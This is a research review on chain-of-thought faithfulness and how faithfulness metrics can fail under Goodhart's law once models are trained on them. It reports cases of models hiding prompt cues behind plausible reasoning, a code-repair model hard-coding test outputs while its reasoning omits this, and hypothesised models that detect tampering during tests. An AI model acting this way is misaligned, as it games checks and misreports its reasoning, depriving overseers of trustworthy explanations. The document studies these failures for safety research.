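# Goodhart's law and chain-of-thought faithfulness: what happens when the metrics become training targets

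## What it means for chain-of-thought reasoning to be faithful, and how it is tested

A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a large language model can write before its final answer. Writing these steps improves models' performance on many arithmetic, commonsense and multi-step problems, and people also read them to find out why a model answered as it did. The steps can explain the answer only if they reflect what produced it, a property known as faithfulness. Since 2023 researchers have built a range of tests to measure faithfulness numerically, and some groups now train models to score well on them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Training on these tests might make a model's reasoning more faithful, or it might only teach the model to write text that scores well.

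*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives an example of how reasoning can be unfaithful. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to reach 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy that total into its last step and answer 32 cm. The step still looks like addition, and the model doesn't mention that the number came from the prompt.

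Reasoning is post-hoc when the model writes it to justify an answer that something else has already settled. This can happen even though the reasoning comes before the answer. As Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the order of the text does not establish what caused what. The prompt alone may determine the answer before the model writes a word.

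### Faithful, correct and plausible

Chain-of-thought reasoning is faithful when it reflects what caused the model's answer, meaning whatever in the prompt or the model produced the answer and would change it if changed. This definition follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Their paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, covers explanations of language models in general and separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

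They also show that an explanation can help people without being faithful. Imagine a system that explains each answer by highlighting words in its input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users will do better with this system because they learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words, even though they learn nothing about how the system reached its answers.

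Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness, although researchers disagree on this. Barez and colleagues call reasoning faithful only if it is both procedurally correct and an accurate reflection of the model's decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not use correct-answer labels, because an explanation should account for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. A definition that leaves out correctness is more useful for testing. By that definition, a model that makes an addition error, writes it down and gives the resulting wrong answer is faithful. A model can also give a right answer with unfaithful reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe one that calculates a hypotenuse as 16, then continues with the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change, so the written steps could not have produced its correct answer.

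Faithfulness is related to simulatability and monitorability. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) uses simulatability as its working definition of faithfulness, under which an explanation is faithful if someone who has read it can correctly predict what the model will do on related inputs. Monitorability is roughly how well an overseer can keep watch on a model through its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

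### Two routes from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define faithfulness more exactly in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. Information can travel from the prompt (P) through the chain of thought (C) to the answer (A), or directly from P to A, which is a shortcut. A model may use both routes at once. They set three conditions that the reasoning must meet to be faithful.

- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer. In symbols, $H(A \mid C)$ is low, where $H$ (entropy) measures how much uncertainty about the answer remains for someone who knows the reasoning.
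- Completeness: given the reasoning, the prompt adds nothing about the answer. In symbols, $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, where $I$ (conditional mutual information) measures how much the prompt would still reduce that uncertainty.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer. Nobody can read this off a transcript. A researcher has to alter C and see what happens to A.

A text can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A model that gets an easy science question right without reasoning may still write a sound explanation that ends in the correct option. That text is sufficient but not necessary, because deleting it would not change the answer. Or suppose that, in the triangle problem, the model writes only that the hypotenuse is 13 cm and then answers 30 cm. If someone changes the 13 to a 14 and the answer changes to 31 cm, the text is necessary. It is also incomplete, because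 the model took the lengths of the legs directly from the prompt. If a model answers at random, its reasoning is complete but not sufficient, because neither the prompt nor the reasoning helps predict the answer.

Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent. This is slightly too strong, because $I(P; A \mid C)$ can never exceed $H(A \mid C)$. If the reasoning fully determines the answer, the prompt can't add any information about it. In practice, the sufficiency score can be good even when the prompt affects the answer directly, because Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency with a separate reference model that predicts the answer from the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning arrives at 30 cm, but the model answers 32 cm because of the planted line. The reference model would confidently predict 30 cm, so the sufficiency score would look fine even though the actual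 answer came from the shortcut. Their code-repair experiments include a similar case. A model given a buggy program and eight visible tests submitted a lookup table that returned the expected output for each test. Its reasoning discussed generic edge cases and never mentioned the test inputs.

The original triangle example is harder to catch. There the reasoning itself contains the false total, "= 32 cm", and that line determines the answer. Given the line, the prompt adds nothing, and editing the line would probably change the answer too. All three requirements hold, yet the reader never learns that a planted sentence caused the answer, because the sentence acted through the reasoning. The requirements are therefore best read as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish causal reasoning, where altering the steps alters the answer, from faithful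 reasoning, which must also include everything relevant.

### Altering the reasoning and watching the answer

The metrics that researchers now use as training targets derive largely from two 2023 papers. In one, Lanham and colleagues, almost all of them at the AI company Anthropic, altered a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. Most of their experiments used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including grade-school science (ARC) and algebra word problems (AQuA). For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought, averaging about four sentences, and then prompted the model for its most likely answer. They then ran four tests, each for a different way the reasoning might be unfaithful.

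In the early answering test, the team truncated each chain after every sentence, starting with no reasoning, and checked whether the model already gave the answer it would give with the full chain. If it did, the remaining sentences were probably post-hoc. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA, another collection of elementary science questions.

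In the mistake-insertion test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model was clearly using its written steps in this case.

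To summarise both tests, the team plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning came before the cut or the error, and took the area over that curve. Zero means the answer never changed, and higher values mean the model leaned more on its reasoning. These are the results of Lanham and colleagues for five of the eight tasks:

| Task | Early answering (area) | Mistake insertion (area) | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
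|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Surprisingly, reasoning barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, even though the model's answers depended on the reasoning more there than on any other task except AQuA. A model can therefore rely on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, and on made-up addition problems, reliance fell as the sums got easier. This is probably because a more capable model can often answer without the steps. If so, these scores partly measure how much a model needs to reason, which is not quite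 the same as whether its reasoning reflects what caused the answer.

The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with strings of dots to test whether the extra text helps only by giving the model more room to compute. If so, the reasoning that produces the answer might not appear in the text. Accuracy did not rise with the dots, and on some tasks it dropped slightly, but the model had not been trained to use filler. Barez and colleagues cite later work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens let models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after training with dense supervision.

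The paraphrasing test checks whether a model stores information in its choice of words or punctuation, where no human reader would find it. Another model reworded the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the original model then finished the chain. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all tasks, which suggests that the model was not relying on information hidden in the phrasing. Of the four tests, this is the only one in which the answer should stay the same if the chain is faithful.

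In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how far the probability of the model's original answer falls after the corruption, on a scale from −1 to 1, rather than only whether the answer flips. A continuous score makes it easier to rank chains of thought against one another, which matters for training on the score.

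An unchanged answer does not show that the model ignored its stated reasoning, however. Barez and colleagues note that models often have several internal routes to the same result, so that when one fails another takes over. If the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answers 12. It may never have used the step, or it may have used it but had another route to the answer. A changed answer can also be hard to interpret. If the altered reasoning is unlike anything the model would normally write or read, the change may only reflect confusion. Lanham and colleagues meant each of their tests to rule out one kind of failure, not to prove faithfulness.

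### Planting a cause in the prompt

In the other 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues altered the prompt and then read the reasoning. They added cues that push the model towards one option but are irrelevant to the question. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example at the top of the prompt was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option the cue favoured and gave reasons for it. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the explanations never mentioned the answer pattern as a factor.

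Chua and colleagues, including Turpin, give an example of how plausible unfaithful reasoning can sound. When GPT-3.5 was asked about oil spills with no cue in the prompt, it reasoned that spills typically reduce the availability of nutrients, which supports option A. When the prompt included a cue towards option B, it reasoned that oil can break down and so increase the nutrients available to plants. Either argument would seem plausible on its own, so a reader has to compare the two to see that the cue influenced the answer.

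Chua and colleagues measure the effect by taking how often the model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it and subtracting how often it picks that answer with no cue. For GPT-3.5, the difference was 23 percentage points when the cue was a user's suggestion. This number measures how easily the model is swayed. It counts as a measure of unfaithfulness only because the model's reasoning so rarely mentions the cue, which they checked by hand in 1,040 responses that followed a cue. For most of the nine cue types they tried, they found no mention of the cue. GPT-3.5 acknowledged the user's suggestion in 4% of cases.

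A cleaner measure is the bias-mention rate, the share of answers changed by a cue whose reasoning mentions the cue's influence. Newer models built for long reasoning do not score especially well on it either. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, the rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

When experimenters plant a cue, they know what caused the answer and can confirm it by removing the cue. Corruption tests don't allow this. However, a planted cue tests only one cause, and a model may mention planted hints while omitting everything else that influenced its answer. A missing mention also doesn't always mean the reasoning is unfaithful. Recent work cited in Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), suggests that a limited computation budget may have cut the reasoning short.

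The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results for the same text. Reasoning like the oil-spill argument could do well on early answering and mistake insertion, since the model may be basing its answer on the argument it has written. The same text would score zero on the bias-mention rate.

### Why there is no gold standard

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that faithfulness metrics cannot, in general, be checked against cases where the truth is known, which would otherwise be a way to settle such disagreements. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's inner process, because if they understood that process they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they cannot supply labelled examples to learn from. Human raters end up measuring plausibility instead. Lanham and colleagues faced the same problem in their experiments and could not say how much weight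 each of their four tests deserved, because they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning.

Sun describes two ways researchers have tried to get around this. In one, experts label chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The other uses special tasks where the model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have computed. Both are useful, but each relies on a notion of truth that is specific to the task and may not carry over to others. Measures of the model's internal activations help in some cases, but they too capture only part of the computation. Some critics argue that many tests of explanations measure only whether a model is consistent with itself.

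Jacovi and Goldberg advised against asking for strict faithfulness, which they thought nobody would ever find, and suggested asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input. That is sensible, but measuring the degree of faithfulness still requires a metric, and every available metric is a proxy for a property that nobody can observe directly. Anyone who trains a model to be more faithful is therefore training it on a proxy.

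Three training methods account for most of the experiments:

- In supervised fine-tuning, researchers select good examples, such as the highest-scoring of several chains of thought for each question, and train the model to reproduce them.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), they give the model pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and train it to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
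- In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, every response receives a reward, and the update favours those that did better than the rest of their group.

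## How a metric stops tracking what it measures once a model is trained on it

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known wording, about a measure that becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a tighter definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Here the goal is faithful reasoning, and the proxy is whichever faithfulness metric a training run rewards. The paper describes four mechanisms that can cause this collapse and often occur together.

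### Four ways the relationship can fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. An imperfect metric equals the goal plus some error, so selecting high scores also selects large errors. Suppose researchers sample several chains of thought per question and keep the one that scores best on early answering, a test that cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes. Some of the chains they keep did produce the answer. Others score well because the model assigned similar probabilities to two answers, so any disturbance would have changed its choice. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

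Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a metric beyond the range in which people observed its relationship to what it measures. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the highest early-answering score for any task was 0.44. A model trained towards a score of 1 would have to avoid settling on an answer until the last sentence, which it could do by delaying the decisive step. The score would then depend more on where that step appears than on what caused the answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

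In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned reward may favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Something similar can happen with faithfulness. A model that honestly explains its answer will mention a hint that influenced it, but training on examples that all contain such an admission can teach a model to write the admission without explaining its answer honestly.

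Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the metric. The usual example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A model might similarly learn to recognise when someone has tampered with its reasoning, and change its answer only then. It would appear to depend heavily on its reasoning during the test but could ignore it the rest of the time.

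### What selection does, in numbers

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let $M$ be a chain's score on the metric and $F$ its true faithfulness, both standard normal, with a correlation of 0.3. The 0.3 is only illustrative, since nobody can observe $F$. For a chain with score $m$, the expected faithfulness is

$$E[F \mid M = m] = 0.3\,m.$$

Suppose we now sample 16 chains for a question and keep the one with the highest score. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected largest of $n$ standard normal draws as $(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$, which is 1.77 for $n = 16$. The metric therefore rises by 1.77 standard deviations on average, and true faithfulness by $0.3 \times 1.77 = 0.53$. About three in ten of the selected chains are still less faithful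 than the average unselected chain.

Stronger selection widens the gap:

| Chains sampled per question | Gain in metric | Gain in true faithfulness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| 256 | 2.82 | 0.85 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 1.46 | 3.41 |

The metric also gets worse at ranking the chains that remain. Among the top sixteenth by score, its correlation with faithfulness falls from 0.3 to about 0.12. Stricter selection still never lowers expected faithfulness, although faithfulness rises by less than a third of what the score suggests. This is because all the chains come from the same unchanged model, and the 0.3 relationship between score and expected faithfulness holds at every score. The score can rise while the answer's cause stays hidden only if that relationship breaks. Training can break it, because the updated model writes new chains, and the old correlation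 may not hold for them.

The result also depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that normal errors produce only a very weak form of the law. If the goal is bounded and the errors are exponential, which makes large errors more common, selection stops helping beyond some point. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so further selection does harm. The paper's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that if the metric and the goal have correlation $\rho$, selecting a smaller share than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can backfire. At a correlation of 0.99, the smallest safe share would be about 14%. By the same formula, keeping the best of 16 would require a correlation of about 0.998, and at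 0.3 no selection would be safe.

In their worst case, the size of the metric's errors depends on the goal. If the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, pushing the metric up drives the goal down without limit. Faithfulness scores have a maximum, so this can't hold literally, but something similar is plausible for written reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning doesn't have to match what the model did, so it can take whatever form scores best and may well get the highest scores.

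### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could lower the true reward. They compare policies, meaning the possible ways a system might behave. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

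$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because it never ranks a set of rooms above one that the owner values more.

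A proxy reward can rarely leave something out safely. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can adopt any policy, including randomised ones, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant and so expresses no preference. The theorem doesn't apply directly to faithfulness, because it covers rewards for what a policy does at each step, while faithfulness also depends on what the model would have done with different reasoning. The definition of hackability still applies, so a faithfulness metric is hackable if some version of the model scores higher than another while being less faithful.

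The definition is deliberately strict. A proxy fails it if any change in the model's behavior would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, even if training never finds that change. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe cases where the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so good results halfway through training don't guarantee good results at the end.

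*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to exploit an older kind of faithfulness metric, used for explanations that highlight the words behind a classifier's prediction. One standard metric, comprehensiveness, measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted. Hsia and colleagues added a detector that recognises inputs with missing words and sets the confidence in the original prediction to zero for those inputs. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one highlighting method, although predictions and explanations on ordinary reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen highlights went from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any method they tried had scored without the detector.

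Corruption tests on a chain of thought have the same weakness, since they also give the model text it would rarely encounter in normal use. Hsia and colleagues built their detector by hand, though, so their result proves that such an exploit exists but not that training would produce one.

### Five results a training run can have

A higher score after training can therefore mean several things, and training may also fail to raise the score. The terms below cover these possibilities, and more than one can apply to the same run.

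| Result | What happened | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Real gain | The reasoning reflects the answer's cause more often. | With known causes of kinds absent from training, the reasoning reveals the cause more often, and held-out measures improve too. |
| Narrow gain | The reasoning improved, but only on cases like the training data. | Known causes come to light more often on familiar kinds of cue or task, with no change on unfamiliar ones. |
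| Hollow gain | The score rose and the answer's cause stayed hidden. | Removing a planted cause still changes the answer, and the reasoning still gives no sign of it. |
| Shifted denominator | The score rose because it now counts different cases. | The rise disappears when researchers compare the same cases before and after training. |
| No gain even on the target | Training did not raise the score it was rewarding. | On new questions of the training kind, the score stays within the variation between repeated runs. |

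The bias-mention rate can rise because its denominator shrinks, which is easy to overlook. The rate covers only the answers that a cue changed, and measures how often the reasoning mentions the cue's influence. Suppose that before training, a cue changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions its influence in 10 of them, a rate of 25%. After training, the cue changes only 12 answers, and the reasoning mentions its influence in 6 of them, all among the original 10. The rate is now 50%. The model is harder to sway, which is an improvement, but it is no more candid about any question than before. Reporting the counts along with the rate would reveal the smaller denominator.

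When a metric rewards a model for admitting that a hint influenced it, researchers need a slightly different check for score gains that don't reflect greater faithfulness. The model could learn to make this admission after every prompt that contains a hint. It would then mention the true cause whenever the hint mattered, but a reader could not tell those cases from the rest. Researchers can test for this by measuring how often the model makes the same admission when removing the hint leaves its answer unchanged.

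Training on a reward can also fail to improve a model. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide whether to speak up in a conversation. They rewarded correct decisions, with a bonus when the reasoning had changed the decision, but any change in decision quality was within the variation between runs. They attribute this to GRPO, because when every response to a prompt makes the same wrong decision, all of them earn zero reward and there is no better response to reinforce.

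### Why no intent to deceive is needed

Skalse and colleagues assume only a search process that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward, which doesn't require the model to represent the metric. Suppose a prompt contains a hint towards option B, and a model trained with GRPO writes eight responses that all answer B because of the hint without mentioning it. In three of them, the steps of the argument are so tightly linked that changing one changes the answer, so those three score best on a corruption test. The update makes tightly linked arguments more likely but doesn't reward mentioning the hint, so the model becomes better at writing self-contained justifications for answers that came from the hint.

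Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general problem as compression. A reward reduces many features of a response to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same reward. Training then tends towards whichever is easier to produce. A learned reward model doesn't prevent this if it judges only the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that such models give high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations because they have no access to the causes behind them. Jia and colleagues note that even when the reasoning isn't rewarded, standard reinforcement learning can raise reward while the model writes little about the shortcuts it takes.

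*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from legal reasoning. The proxy rewarded surface features of the text and did not penalise failing to commit to an answer, so the best policy was to stay non-committal. The trained model became more non-committal on every task. On 84 held-out examples, its proxy score rose but its correctness did not.

A model's score can rise without real improvement even if the model is not deliberately gaming the metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set deliberate gaming aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak to attempt it. Wang and colleagues argue that large models can now reason about how they are evaluated, which would add to the problem.

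### A test of stated reasons under search pressure

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, tried to watch a metric of this kind fail. In their experiments a language model designs machine-learning pipelines: it picks input features, a type of classifier and its settings, and writes out its reasons. Their metric, the Rationale Consistency Score, checks each stated reason by contradicting it. If the model claims that a feature matters, the system removes the feature, retrains the classifier and records how far accuracy falls. For a pipeline $P$ with a set of claims $E$, the basic score is

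$$\mathrm{RCS}(P) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{C \in E} \max\bigl(0,\; Q(P) - Q(P^{\neg C})\bigr),$$

where $Q$ is accuracy and $P^{\neg C}$ is the pipeline with claim $C$ contradicted. The language model's weights never change. A search procedure tries 16 to 19 designs per run, rates each by accuracy plus a weighted RCS, and feeds recommendations into the next prompt. The study covers six datasets and 180 runs.

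The score is an average over the claims the model states, so the model can raise it by stating fewer claims. If two of eight claims matter and each costs 0.04 in accuracy when contradicted, the score is 0.01. Stating only one of those two would raise it to 0.04 but tell the reader much less. Lee and colleagues looked for this by raising the weight on RCS until its average contribution was up to 64 times the spread in accuracy between designs. The number of claims did not fall significantly on any dataset. When they explained the scoring rule to the model and told it to state fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets. The model could therefore shorten its lists, but the search never found this way of raising the score. Lee and colleagues do not count this as robustness, since the feedback never included the number of claims and the runs were short.

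The gap between the scores and what they were meant to measure was larger when the model could test its claims before committing to them. In one version, it could remove a feature and see the effect, up to four times per design. The table compares runs without and with these tests. The held-out score is RCS on data that the search never used.

| Dataset | Claims per design | Share of tested claims that passed | Held-out score |
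|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-G (credit risk) | 12.4 → 11.7 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Madelon (synthetic) | 25.6 → 14.8 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Ecommerce (product text) | 17.6 → 12.6 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.069 → 0.024 |
| Breast cancer | 10.5 → 10.3 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Butterfly (images) | 15.5 → 14.3 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.093 → 0.090 |
| Electricity (prices) | 8.9 → 11.1 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.040 → 0.041 |

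Credit-G is the only dataset where the pass rate clearly rose and the held-out score clearly fell. Anyone watching only the pass rate would have recorded an improvement. However, the scoring rules cap the measured effect of each claim for pipelines with ten features or fewer. On Credit-G, all the winning pipelines with test access were that small and none of the others were, so the cap may account for part of the fall in the held-out score. On Madelon and Ecommerce, the held-out score fell by at least half, but it varied widely between runs.

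Lee and colleagues say their most direct evidence that such a metric can backfire comes from a different comparison. On Ecommerce, in their original set-up, the held-out score fell from 0.163 to 0.056 when RCS was included in the objective. It is hard to attribute that fall to RCS, because it contributed less than 1% of the spread in accuracy there, and when they raised its weight enormously on the same dataset, the held-out score was higher than with no weight (0.138 against 0.069).

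The study therefore suggests, but does not clearly demonstrate, that the proxy diverged from what it measures. Even the held-out score is the same metric applied to new data. It measures whether a feature matters to the finished classifier, and a feature can matter there without being the reason the language model chose it.

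## Training on tests that cut short or corrupt the reasoning

Training on early answering or mistake insertion rewards a model for changing its answer when the text of its reasoning changes. The model can do this without revealing why it wrote that text.

### What earns the reward

Let $A(P, C)$ be the answer a model gives to prompt $P$ after reasoning $C$, and let $C'$ be the same reasoning after someone has cut it short or inserted a mistake. In its simplest form, the reward is

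$$r = \mathbb{1}[A(P, C) \neq A(P, C')],$$

which is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Some methods use the fall in the original answer's probability instead. Either way, the reward doesn't depend on whether $C$ mentions the parts of $P$ that led to the answer.

*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, warns that reinforcement learning based mainly on format and correct answers can produce accurate but unfaithful "reasoning shells", where the answer earns the reward even if the reasoning is incoherent. Jia and colleagues describe a typical failure in which a misleading hint changes a model's answer but barely changes its reasoning. Cutting that reasoning short would probably not change the answer, so rewarding answers that depend on the reasoning would discourage this behaviour.

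However, faithfulness requires more than dependence. *CASE* (2026), which proposes its own training method, treats strengthening the reasoning's influence on the answer and suppressing the prompt's direct influence as separate goals. A reward for dependence serves only the first.

The reward also doesn't depend on what the answer changes to. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It replaces an intermediate step with one that doesn't follow from the question, then measures whether the solution depends on the question or on the step. Suppose the question is (3 + 4) × 2 and someone changes the model's step from "7 × 2" to "9 × 2". A model that uses the changed step answers 18, and one that ignores it answers 14. A reward for any change would give 18 and 5 equal credit, although only 18 suggests that the model used the step.

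Training on mistake insertion could also teach a model to follow errors it would otherwise have corrected. A model that points out the inserted mistake and returns to its original answer gets no reward, even though its reasoning may be entirely faithful.

### Depending on a reasoning block, whatever it contains

A model may need some text in the place where its reasoning usually goes, without depending much on what the text says. Mendi and Bent found evidence of this in *Why2Speak*, the study of when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Their dataset has about 173,000 decision points from roughly 16,000 synthetic conversations, and speaking is the right choice at about 13% of them. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters that can run with its reasoning switched on or off. They trained it with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt, and used the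 reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}] \times (1 + 0.3 \times \text{dep}),$$

where dep is 1 if completing the reasoning changes the decision the model would have made from a shortened version. A correct decision earns 1 or 1.3, and a wrong one earns nothing.

Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the untrained model's decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all of these changes were from silence to speech. With its reasoning switched off, the model speaks at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, and disrupting the reasoning pushes it towards this default. The raw rate of change therefore depends partly on whether the model has an intact block of reasoning at all, so a high rate isn't enough to show that its decisions depend heavily on the content of that reasoning.

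To isolate the effect of content, Mendi and Bent subtracted the rate for halved reasoning from the rate for filler. The difference, 0.126, measures how much better the first half of the real reasoning preserved the original decision than filler did. The effect is modest but statistically reliable.

They also trained a version of the model whose bonus depended on a comparison with an empty reasoning block. That version probably had a worse flaw. If an empty block has the same effect as switching reasoning off, the model would almost always speak when given one. Correct decisions to stay silent would then almost always earn the bonus, and correct decisions to speak almost never would, so the bonus would depend more on which decision the model made than on how it reasoned.

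The table gives decision quality as macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for speaking and staying silent so that the rarer choice counts as much as the more common one. The content effect is the filler rate minus the halved-reasoning rate, reported separately for each repeated training run.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.536 | 0.126 |
| Reward for correct decisions only | 0.520 | 0.046, −0.070, 0.110 |
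| With bonus, compared with empty reasoning | 0.549 | not reported |
| With bonus, compared with shortened reasoning | 0.500 | 0.080, 0.110, 0.063 |

Mendi and Bent report a score of 0.549 for the faithfulness reward in their main comparison, but their tests of dependence used the model that scored 0.500. They treat all the differences in decision quality as noise. The content effect also varied more between runs with the same reward than between rewards. The three accuracy-only runs spanned a range of 0.18, while the averages for the two rewards differed by less than 0.06. The effect was positive in every run with the bonus, but it was smaller in all six trained models than in the model before training.

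Mendi and Bent conclude that the quantity they targeted did not improve, which would place the run under "no gain even on the target". But the figures they publish for the trained models measure the content effect, not the raw rate of change that the bonus rewarded.

They interpret the result as a form of Goodhart's law, because a model could raise the reward by depending more on having a reasoning block without depending more on its content. The filler test makes that plausible. But a model that had learned to do this would have earned the bonus more often, and they report no increase. Their interpretation explains why the reward was a poor proxy, but the experiment doesn't show a model exploiting it.

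The model may have had too little to learn from. In the original training, about 15 of every 16 groups of responses earned identical rewards and so produced no update. A longer run with more varied responses reduced this to about 3 in 16, but decision quality levelled off at the same point. Mendi and Bent used that run to study decision quality, so it does not show whether stronger training would have increased dependence.

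The model's reasoning may also have been fairly faithful to begin with. Before the reasoning began, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) predicted the decision only slightly better than a classifier given just the conversation, scoring 0.66 versus 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the end of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.98. This suggests that the model usually made its decision while reasoning, which would leave less post-hoc reasoning for the reward to correct.

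The share of cases in which the model's stated reason for speaking matched the dataset's label rose from 38% before training to 43% after training for accuracy and 47% with the bonus. This score measures whether the stated reason is correct, not whether it caused the decision, so the rise doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. The labels are also hard to apply. Two people who sorted 120 of the explanations into the same categories agreed on only 38% of them.

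### Answering worse without the reasoning

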